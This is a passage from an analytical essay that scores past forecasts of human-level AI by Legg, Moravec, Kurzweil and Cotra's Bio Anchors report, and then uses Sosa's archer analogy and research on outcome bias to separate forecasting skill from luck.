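He looked to neuroscience and machine learning for the algorithms. He thought the brain resembled a sensible design for an AGI, with a system for reinforcement learning and a cortex that learns patterns at many levels of detail. Neuroscientists were beginning to understand the reinforcement learning system but not the cortex. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something powerful enough to serve as the cortex. His candidates included deep belief networks, an early kind of deep learning in which each layer learns to model the patterns in the layer below.

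He gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the average of his distribution, with a 90% probability that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. At the end of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged and added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could also solve simple problems that were new to it.

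| What Legg forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer with 10¹⁸ operations per second | 2020 | The fastest machine, Fugaku in Japan, reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020; Frontier in the United States passed 10¹⁸ in 2022 |
| Learned models able to fill the role of the cortex | End of 2019 | Close in kind, but not yet powerful enough |
| A mostly learned proto-AGI | End of 2019 | DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, without hearing |
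| Human-level AGI | Most likely 2025; average 2028 | Open |

Supercomputers fell short of the forecast by a little more than half and reached it two years late, which is good for a ten-year forecast. Legg's figure of 10²⁰ operations per second before 2030 looks much worse on the same test, which measures high-precision arithmetic. The leading machine at the end of 2024 managed about 1.7 × 10¹⁸, so the top speed would have to rise nearly sixtyfold in five years. But in 2024 the company xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 chips that could each do about 10¹⁵ lower-precision operations per second, a theoretical total of 10²⁰. Legg named the high-precision test, so a strict scorer should use it, but the lower-precision figure is more relevant to AI.

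In his forecast about the cortex, he got the general type of method right but the specific techniques wrong. Researchers had largely abandoned deep belief networks within a few years, and the other techniques he listed did not lead to the large models either. But language models fit quite well with his description of what he wanted, "hierarchical temporal generative models", meaning layered networks that learn to produce sequences. By the end of 2019 the best-known language model was GPT-2, which could write a convincing paragraph but was too limited to serve as the cortex he had in mind. GPT-3 followed six months later. Developers now also train language models further with reinforcement learning, so his general picture of a learned model of the world plus a reward system has held up too.

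By 2019 the individual abilities needed for proto-AGI existed, but nobody had put them all into one system. Gato, a single network that could hold a conversation, describe pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, came more than two years late and could not process sound. Some of Legg's defenders say that a laboratory could have built such a system in 2019 if it had tried hard enough. That may be true, but Goertzel's defenders say much the same about his ten-year forecast, and a scorer who rejects the excuse for one should reject it for the other. As a founder of DeepMind, Legg was also unusually well placed to help his forecast come true.

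The events in these interim forecasts happened two or three years later than predicted, which is a small error over a decade. By most definitions, 2025 also passed without AGI, but it was only the most likely year in a range that runs to 2036. If AGI is late by the same amount, it will arrive in 2027 or 2028. Three forecasts are weak evidence for this estimate, but Moravec and Goertzel have no comparable set of interim forecasts that came this close.

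Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, questioned Legg's confidence in the comments at the time. He wrote that a 90% probability for an 18-year window needed some explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed, and mentioned Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends gave similar dates, but admitted that his choice of people to ask was probably biased. In a 2011 interview, he said he was 90% confident of AGI by 2050, a later date than his 2009 range suggests.

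Legg's date almost certainly did not depend on deep belief networks. In 2009 he wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years, and Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues introduced those networks only in 2006. Legg told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed the forecast around 2001, after Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades and make scalable learning algorithms increasingly valuable. That is a later recollection, but it fits what he wrote in 2009. Kurzweil's influence also means that the two men's forecasts should not count as independent.

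Legg had the best date of anyone in the movement and also one of the best ideas of how AI would get there, so he isn't an example of someone who got the decade right and the route wrong. He did not expect AGI to come from an integrative cognitive architecture. When Shulman asked him about cognitive science, from which Goertzel had taken much of his design, Legg said it usually seemed shaky to him, almost like philosophy, and that the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

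### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky wrote his 2021 essay mainly against a report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Cotra had estimated how much computation it would take to train a network the size of a brain, and got a median date of 2050. Yudkowsky thought she had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different number. In his view the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing an AGI needs at each level of knowledge. AGI becomes possible in the first year *t* when

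*A*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*))

Here *A* is the available computing power, *K* is the state of knowledge, and *R* is the computing power that someone with that knowledge would need. Moravec had a good graph of *A* but none of *K*, and for *R* he substituted the amount of computation that the evolved brain happens to use. An engineer who understood minds perfectly could manage with far less than that, and one who understood nothing might need far more. *R* falls as researchers learn more, but Moravec's estimate from the retina could not show how fast.

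Yudkowsky observes that the brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. They also use computation differently, so he thinks the brain's computation is just as useless for setting a date.

He is right that the brain figure cannot give a date by itself. Moravec's idle monkey-sized computers of 2009 illustrate this well, since *A* had reached the level Moravec asked for and *K* had not caught up. But the comparison with watts goes too far. A supply of 20 watts never held AI back, so nobody would expect progress to follow it. Moravec had at least some evidence that AI's abilities rose when researchers got faster machines, and the success of scaling since 2012 has added much more.

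Yudkowsky also cites a joke by the writer Charles Platt that forecasts of strong AI always put it thirty years away. This would count against the forecasters if their dates kept getting later as the years passed, as Moravec's did between 1974 and 1999. But Kurzweil's date has been 2029 since 1999, so it was thirty years away then and is three years away now. Legg has also barely changed his date in 25 years. If they had just been choosing a comfortable distance, their dates would be in the 2050s by now.

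Yudkowsky's objection affects Legg less than the others, because Legg gave no figure for the brain's computing power and said that algorithms were the main question. Yudkowsky thought forecasters should admit that nobody can time AGI until perhaps two years before it arrives. He concedes that his own youthful dates were failures and says that people should judge his later argument separately. That is fair, but his guess in the essay about scaling now looks doubtful. He suspected that a network built like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level. Developers have since changed their training methods enough that nobody has run exactly that test, but large networks have kept improving well past the point where he expected them to stop.

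### The defence of Moravec

Shulman gave the most substantial reply in the essay's comments. He argued that forecasters should pay the most attention to computing power, though it is not the only input, because the computing power applied to AI had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. He thought Moravec's methods were looking "pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". He conceded that AI's abilities were years behind Moravec's schedule and that the slowing growth in computing per dollar had surprised both Moravec and Kurzweil. But he said that a boom in AI that used enormous amounts of computation had begun at about the scale Moravec's figures suggested.

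Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that knowledge matters less than computing power, because no plausible amount of computing would turn the chatbots of the 1960s into GPT-3. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, answered that every algorithm stops benefiting from extra computing at some point, and that new algorithms matter largely because they push that point further out. If so, hardware supplies most of the growth, but only while researchers keep finding algorithms that can use it, and a forecast based on hardware assumes that they will. This doesn't settle how much of AI's progress came from better algorithms.

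The pseudonymous essayist Gwern has defended Moravec more warmly. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after GPT-3 appeared, he argued that simple networks keep gaining new abilities as they get more data and computation, and that most AI researchers had wrongly dismissed this possibility. Moravec had said for decades that enough computing power would lead to the algorithms. In a 2024 interview with Patel, Gwern treated GPT-3 as the decisive public evidence for the view of AI that he associates with Moravec, Legg and Kurzweil. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he added that Moravec had presented cheap computing as the point when research could properly start, and had never claimed that AI would appear at once. Deep learning also took off only some time after suitable chips existed.

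That defence makes the forecast more reasonable but also harder to test. If AI may arrive an unspecified number of years after the hardware, the hardware date is little help in predicting when AI will come. Moravec did specify the delay in 1999, when he gave 2040 as his date for AI, so 2040 is the date to judge him by.

Gwern (2026) wrote *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* for a journalist who had arranged to interview Moravec after his nearly two decades of public silence. Gwern introduces one question by assuming Moravec's "vindication", and in another calls his 1988 forecast of 10 trillion operations per second for $1,000 remarkably accurate. The forecast was too cautious, since Moravec had said 2030 and a $699 graphics card passed that speed in 2017. Gwern also asks whether language models that reason and write code, while robots remain mostly in factories, contradict Moravec's belief that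 intelligence has to grow from perception and movement. These models do contradict the order he expected, in which reasoning came last.

Gwern consulted GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, whose response criticized the list and offered another. The new list included a question about which parts of the forecast were right by accident and one about the difference between training an AI and running one. Moravec estimated the power needed to run a brain, but training accounts for much of the computation behind a modern model. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken a computer as fast as Moravec's brain about a century, so his estimate for running a brain was too low for training. But he had also imagined factory computers with 1,000 times the power of a robot's brain, and one of those could have trained GPT-3 in about five weeks. Training GPT-4, which by outside estimates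 took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would have taken the same computer more than six years.

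## A forecast with the right route and a late date

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, was the main target of Yudkowsky's essay. It relied on scaling neural networks, the method that later produced the advances of the 2020s, but its median date was in the early 2050s. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that date no longer plausible and says most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The forecast is still unresolved, and its date is close to the recent expert panel's median of 2050, but some of the numbers behind it have already turned out to be wrong.

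Choosing a route was easier for Cotra than for the AGI movement. She finished the main part of her draft, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), about two months after GPT-3 appeared. The draft grew out of discussions with Paul Christiano and with Dario Amodei, who then led research at OpenAI. Jared Kaplan and colleagues there had just shown that language models improve steadily with scale. Many researchers still doubted that scaling would go much further, so she deserves some credit for the route, but less than someone who had chosen it in 2007.

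### How Bio Anchors reached the 2050s

Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Reviewers usually treat this as a forecast of AGI, although her definition sets a later milestone.

She first asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology, the "anchors". One was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Another was the total for all the animal brains in evolutionary history. The most important anchors assumed a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, and estimated the cost of training it:

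training computation = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term is the "horizon", the time the network must run before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one learning to manage a research project might have to run for months first, which would make each example require millions of times more computation. Cotra therefore calculated separate results for short, medium and long horizons.

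She then weighted the anchors. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the anchors shared 90% of the probability, and the other 10% covered the possibility that all of them were much too low. This produced a wide distribution for the computation required.

Finally, she forecast how much computation a developer could use in each future year. She expected companies to spend more, chips to become cheaper, and better algorithms to achieve more with each operation. Multiplying these three factors gives effective compute. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below that year's effective compute. In her forecast, that chance passed 50% in the early 2050s.

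### The rate she got wrong

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor model in which AI speeds up AI research as it improves. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox checked Davidson's model in a 2025 report card, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections from companies' plans. Alexander thinks most of the criticisms apply to Cotra too, and gives these figures for yearly growth:

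| | Forecast | Report card |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 is the forecast of 3.6 divided by 1.3. It is a coincidence that 3.6 appears twice.) On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation, which is impressive given how many data centres companies have built since. But they ignored the possibility that companies would also run each training job for longer.

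Cotra based her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one experiment. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much computation it took to train newer image-recognition networks to match the Toronto network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

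That is a gain of about 1.7 times a year, but Cotra used only 1.3. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a simple benchmark but not for a transformative system, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She also had Christiano's summary of an older Katja Grace study of problems such as chess and Go, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra's rate is equivalent to a halving time of about 32 months, near the slow end of that range.

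This adjustment caused a little under a third of her error in the algorithmic rate, and the rest came from relying on the ImageNet result. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between an easy task, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements, and a hard one. By 2019, matching a 2012 network was an easy task, unlike improving the best language models.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted that warning in a critique, where he argued that her elaborate model depended on one or two numbers. He was right about that, although he thought the most important number was the falling price of chips.

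### From a growth rate to a date

If effective compute has to grow by a factor of *G*, and it grows *g* times a year, the number of years needed is

*T* = log *G* / log *g*

Alexander puts the gap in 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude, so *G* is a trillion.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth implied by a date of 2053 | 2.3 times | 33 | 2053 |
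| The same, but with algorithms improving 3.0 times a year instead of 1.3 | 5.3 times | 17 | 2037 |
| The report card's rate for effective compute | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

Changing the algorithmic rate alone brings the date forward by about sixteen years. Crox got about 2030 when he ran Davidson's model with the new figures. One would expect a slightly earlier date from that model, because in it AI speeds up its own development.

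The table starts with 2.3 because the forecast rate of 3.6 can't have applied for the whole period. A trillionfold increase at 3.6 times a year takes 22 years, which would give a date of 2042. Cotra expected growth to slow down, since spending on a single training run can't keep multiplying once it takes up a noticeable share of the economy.

As with Moravec's figure for the brain, an error in the amount of computation required usually moves the date less, so Alexander says the choice between horizons hardly matters. That is true if computation grows 10.7-fold a year, because a thousandfold error then moves the date by less than three years, but at Cotra's own average growth rate the same error moves it by eight.

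Her requirement may also have been too high. Six years of growth at 10.7 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 1.5 million, which is only about six of the twelve orders of magnitude. If AGI arrives in 2028, she will have overestimated the requirement several thousandfold, and fast algorithmic progress will explain only part of her mistake.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. He seems to be right. Cotra gave a wide range for the computation required but a fixed rate for algorithmic progress, and an error in that rate grows every year. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median estimate.

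### How much of the progress came from computing power

Cotra, Moravec and Legg all based their forecasts on computing power, an approach that looks weaker if most of the progress came from better algorithms. By the report card's figures, the two contributed about equally, with computation supplying 54% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Other evidence suggests that algorithms contributed more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

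Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, can see figures that outsiders have to guess. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, so training computation grew by a factor of at most 2.6 a year between GPT-3 and these models. Cotra's forecast of 2.8 was about right for these models, though it looks low beside the report card's 3.6.

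Kaplan added that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high. This also affects estimates of algorithmic progress, because researchers usually can't observe it directly. They estimate how much models have improved, account for the growth in computation, and credit algorithms with the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress. Suppose models have improved by the equivalent of a twelvefold increase in effective compute. If computation grew fourfold, algorithms get credit for a factor of three, but if it only doubled, they get credit for a factor of six.

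Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. There is no contradiction, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms as well as to train the finished model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

With the same amount of labour, ten times the computation for experiments would make progress 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are rough, but companies seem to value computing power this highly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that presumably pays for serving customers. Even so, a company can keep its final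 training runs fairly small and still use enormous amounts of computation to learn how to do them well.

Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to separate the effects of better methods from those of more computation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's data on three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan uses these data to show how much reinforcement learning can add. Reinforcement learning is a better method, but it also takes additional computation, so the improvement could count as either.

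### Algorithms that need scale

Multiplying computation by algorithmic progress assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large models equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team wanted to know which improvements were responsible.

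The researchers took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most individual improvements made less than a twofold difference. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested brought the total factor to about 76.

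Much larger gains appeared when they trained networks of different sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. The team extended these trends to the scale of 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
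| Other improvements | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The second change corrected Kaplan's 2020 advice, which allocated too much computation to larger models and too little to more data. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total, and both matter more as models grow.

The exact figures are uncertain because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, about one six-thousandth of GPT-3's size, and a small change in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the result considerably. The total is also smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. But the transformer's advantage was already growing in the experiments, before any extrapolation.

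If this is right, the progress can't be divided neatly between computation and algorithms. The transformer would have been only modestly useful on 2012 hardware, but without it developers in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times more computation to get the same results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training computation to exploit them, and further improvements then have no effect until more chips are available.

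The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger "mixture of experts" models, which are transformers that use only some of their weights for each word. Their efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer trained with the same computation stays at about twofold, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero.

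Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this makes little difference when a company measures progress over short periods. In his example, a 2026 model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations performs as well as a model using 2025 algorithms and 10²⁶ operations, so the new algorithms seem about 3.3 times as efficient. At the company's 2025 budget of 10²⁵ operations, the gain might have been 2.5 times, not much less. Davidson made up these numbers to explain the method, and he wants companies to publish real ones. His point is reasonable for a single year, but Cotra was forecasting three decades in which computation would grow enormously.

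These results help the forecasters who bet on computing power. Some of the progress that people attribute to algorithms would not have happened without far more computation, so computing power has a large role even in Kaplan's account. But the results don't make the dates any easier to calculate, because a forecaster has to predict both how quickly computation will grow and how much more the algorithms will achieve as a result.

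### What the right route could not provide

Cotra expected scaling to work, so she chose sensible things to measure. She still had to estimate how fast each would grow, and she couldn't derive the rate of algorithmic progress from her belief in neural networks. A forecaster with the right route can therefore still get the date wrong, even after deriving it carefully from that route. Legg's much simpler forecast of 2028 now looks better than hers, and so does the view of Yudkowsky, who rejected her whole method but expected AGI before 2050.

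Cotra's approach did have the advantage of making her forecast easy to correct. Crox could replace a few growth rates and get a date around 2030, whereas nobody can get a useful date by correcting a number in Goertzel's plan for Novamente. But Alexander likes the new result partly because it matches what people already believe in 2026, and a correction made with that knowledge is not a successful prediction.

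By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she discusses an investigation by METR, where she now works, and concludes that Anthropic seems to have already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold is met when progress is at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's help is plausibly the reason for the speedup. Her 2020 model had no term for AI speeding up its own development, so it could have given a date that was too late even with the right rates for the early 2020s.

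## Telling skill from luck in a forecast that came close

If Legg's simple forecast turns out better than Cotra's detailed one, he may have understood something she missed. But so many people have published dates for AGI that a few would look good by now whatever had happened. If AGI arrives in 2028, we will need a way to tell whether the people who named that year were skilful or lucky.

### Sosa's archer

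In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), the philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguished skill from luck by comparing forming a belief to shooting an arrow. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, "adroit" if the archer shot it skilfully, and "apt" if it hit the target because the archer shot it skilfully. Sosa held that knowledge requires a belief to be apt, so a lucky guess is not knowledge even when it is true.

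By the same standard, a forecaster deserves full credit for a date that is accurate because of their skill. A skilful forecast that misses deserves some credit for the skill, and an accurate forecast made without skill deserves none.

A forecaster who picks a year and keeps it whatever happens is like a stopped clock, which may show the right time but would show the same time an hour later. Kurzweil and Legg have each kept roughly the same date for about 25 years, but that matters less than whether they would have changed it if the evidence had changed. Legg expected computing power to keep growing exponentially, and it did, so he had little reason to change his date. The $1,000 computer with the power of a brain that Kurzweil predicted is late by his 1999 figures, and he still says 2029.

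Sosa also imagined an archer who shoots well, but whose arrow is blown off course by one gust of wind and back into the bullseye by another. The shot is accurate and skilful, but it isn't accurate because of the skill. Something like this may have happened to Kurzweil. Computing became cheaper more slowly than he expected, which by itself would have delayed AI. Then companies started spending billions of dollars on computers, which more than made up for the delay. If AGI arrives in 2029, even an admirer of his original calculation should hesitate to give him full credit for the year, because he deserves credit for the effect of that spending only to the extent that he predicted it.

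A forecaster whose two errors cancel deserves less credit, because the forecast itself was badly made. Suppose that in 2008 someone predicts AGI in 2028, assuming that it needs 10,000 times the available computing power and that computing power doubles every 18 months. AGI actually needs 10 million times the available power, but each doubling takes only about ten months, so it still arrives in 2028. Correcting only the requirement would have moved the predicted date to 2043, so the forecaster was right by luck. An archer who aims left because she knows her bow pulls to the right shows skill, because she can compensate the same way on her next shot.

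| Case | Accurate | Skilful | Accurate because skilful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped clock | Yes | No | No |
| Arrow blown off course and back | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two errors that cancel | Yes | No | No |
| Good forecast that an unforeseeable war delays | No | Yes | No |
| Good forecast in ordinary conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Outcome bias

Most people don't make these distinctions very well once they know how things turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* with descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

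Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 such cases on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their instructions were to judge the decision itself and the quality of the thinking behind it. Each student saw both versions of a case, far apart in the questionnaire.

| Decision | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
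| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Physician orders a test too inaccurate to affect the treatment | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Physician chooses between two equally good tests, which indicates disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 |
| The same choice, but the test indicates disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 |

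Decisions scored 0.70 points higher on average when they had turned out well. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs and the failed version higher in only 9%. They rated both versions equally in the rest, but many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment probably understated the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports the same bias in a repeat of the experiment with 692 people, none of whom saw both versions.

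Baron and Hershey ran four more experiments, some about gambling for money. In the gambling experiments, people judged a choice more favorably when the option the gambler had turned down went badly. When asked, people said they should not take outcomes into account, but they did anyway.

The physician knew about the 8% risk and could only weigh it against the benefits, so the patient's death was no evidence of whether he had weighed it well. In the same way, the arrival of AGI in 2028 would not make an argument published in 2007 any stronger than it was then.

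Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence, though, and Baron and Hershey explain when. A decision maker may have known things that the person judging the decision does not, and a good result then suggests that this private information was good. This could help a respondent to the AGI-09 survey who gave a year without explaining it, but it helps Kurzweil much less, because he published his reasons at length. An outcome can also show how the world works, just as someone learns a little about an unfamiliar deck of cards by drawing a red one. In 1999 nobody knew how well one could forecast AI from computing power, so the success of one such forecast is some evidence that the method works, but only a little.

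### Many people, many dates

Even that one card is worth less if we looked through the deck to find it. Suppose 50 people each pick a date for AGI at random, and each has a 10% chance of landing within two years of the right one. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

Suppose fifty people independently guess when AGI will arrive, and each has a 10% chance of coming close by luck. On average, five of them will. Even with only ten people, the chance that at least one comes close is 65%. So in a group of fifty, somebody will nearly always appear to have predicted AGI, and the media will interview that person rather than the others.

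Real forecasters don't pick dates at random, but their habits make it even harder to tell skill from luck. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If the same share of 50 forecasters in 2005 had done this, at least 17 would have named a year between 2020 and 2030. They could have got the decade right without knowing anything about AI. People with the same habit in 1965 would have named a year between 1980 and 1990 and been wrong.

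Habit explains some good dates better than others. When Legg published his 2028 date in 2009, it was 19 years ahead, in the middle of the usual range. But he said then that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years, so his original date was about 26 years ahead, and Kurzweil's was 30 years ahead.

The random picks in the calculation were also independent, whereas AGI forecasters read and talk to one another. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. When friends share a date, they make fewer independent guesses than it seems, but if the date is right, several of them are right together, as Kurzweil and Legg may be.

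Surveys have the same problem. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Together, their answers covered nearly every possibility. If AGI arrives in 2028, the 42% will have been right, but they would also have been right if it arrived in the year 3000.

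One person can also make several forecasts. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he said 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not before the end of the century, and by 1970 he had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years. If AGI had appeared in any year from 1972 to 2004, his admirers could have quoted a forecast that fitted. Good was right to change his mind as the evidence came in, but anyone who credited him with the correct date would have to count his other forecasts too, as with Moravec's from the 1970s.

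### Evidence of skill

Archers can show their skill by hitting the target again. AGI will arrive only once, so nobody can build up a record of predicting it, and the best substitute is a record of predicting other things along the way. Suppose a forecaster makes three intermediate predictions, each with a 20% chance of coming true by luck. The chance of getting all three by luck is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

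That is impressive for someone we chose in advance. It is less impressive if we chose the best of 50 forecasters afterwards, because there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the 50 would get all three right by luck. Predictions that depend on the same trend also tend to come true together, so three of them are weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. Legg's interim forecasts, mostly two or three years out, are the best record of this kind that anyone in the AGI movement has, but they are not conclusive.

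A forecaster's stated reasons give us more to check than the date does, because each reason can be right or wrong separately. Le Verrier and Lowell both pointed astronomers to roughly the right part of the sky, but only Le Verrier was right about why a planet should be there. Legg correctly predicted that computing power would keep growing and that learning algorithms would benefit from it. Kurzweil was right about the general direction of computing, but wrong to expect the design for AI to come mainly from brain scans.

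A good record must also include the failures, because a forecaster who made a hundred predictions and cites only the best three has given very little evidence of skill.

### Aaronson on being wrong

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, said in a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in 2009 that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that it could plausibly take thousands of years. His "uncertainty was in the exponent", meaning that he didn't know even roughly how many digits the number of years would have. After people on Twitter dug up the recording in December 2023, Aaronson agreed in *On being wrong about AI* that he had been wrong.

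Aaronson also partly defended his earlier scepticism. He had correctly doubted Yudkowsky's expectation that somebody would discover a revolutionary key to AI. Few people, even among AI experts, had foreseen what neural networks would do after 2012. Kurzweil was a notable exception, but he had made many other confident predictions, such as a singularity around 2045, that seemed to Aaronson so absurdly precise that no sound method could have produced them. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle by which he should have predicted the outcome. Researchers still could not explain deep learning well enough to say which abilities would appear at which scale.

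A reader called Pete asked whether extending Kurzweil's curves didn't count as such a principle. Aaronson answered that it was at most a heuristic, which seemed to have worked this time but had failed at other times. He also compared Kurzweil to the people who got rich by buying Bitcoin in 2010, many of whom seemed less like farsighted geniuses than like believers in every new thing. Someone who makes many bets can win one by chance, just as one forecaster among many can be right by chance.

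Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, asks whether the people who ignored neural networks were "wrong, or just unlucky". He usually trusts graphs of trends, but he could not remember one for neural networks' performance that he should have believed. He thinks very general methods do worst when computers are slow and data is scarce, because researchers then get better results by building their own knowledge into narrower programs. Neural networks therefore looked useless and attracted little money, and without money nobody could run the experiments that would have shown otherwise. Anyone who appealed to the computers of 2010 or 2030 sounded like a wishful thinker. If Gwern is right, Aaronson's doubts were reasonable for a long time.

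Misha Belkin, another commenter, made a similar point by imagining a chemist in 1880 who is asked about turning lead into gold. The chemist would be right to dismiss it as alchemy, given what chemists knew then, even though physicists later found that one element can change into another. The comparison is a little too generous to the sceptics of 2009, because the human brain already showed that matter can be intelligent, while nobody in 1880 had seen lead become gold.

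A reader called Steve E told Aaronson, "You were wrong for the right reasons," and added that Yudkowsky was right for the wrong ones. In Sosa's terms, that would make Aaronson's forecast a skilful shot that missed. This is a fair description of his doubts about a revolutionary key, but not of his forecast as a whole. Suppose his uncertainty really was in the exponent and ran from 10 years to 10,000, with equal probability for each factor of ten. One third of the probability then falls between 10 and 100 years, and about 10% falls between 10 and 20 years. Counting from 2009, that is a 10% chance of a date between 2019 and 2029, so his stated view should have made him take an early date seriously.

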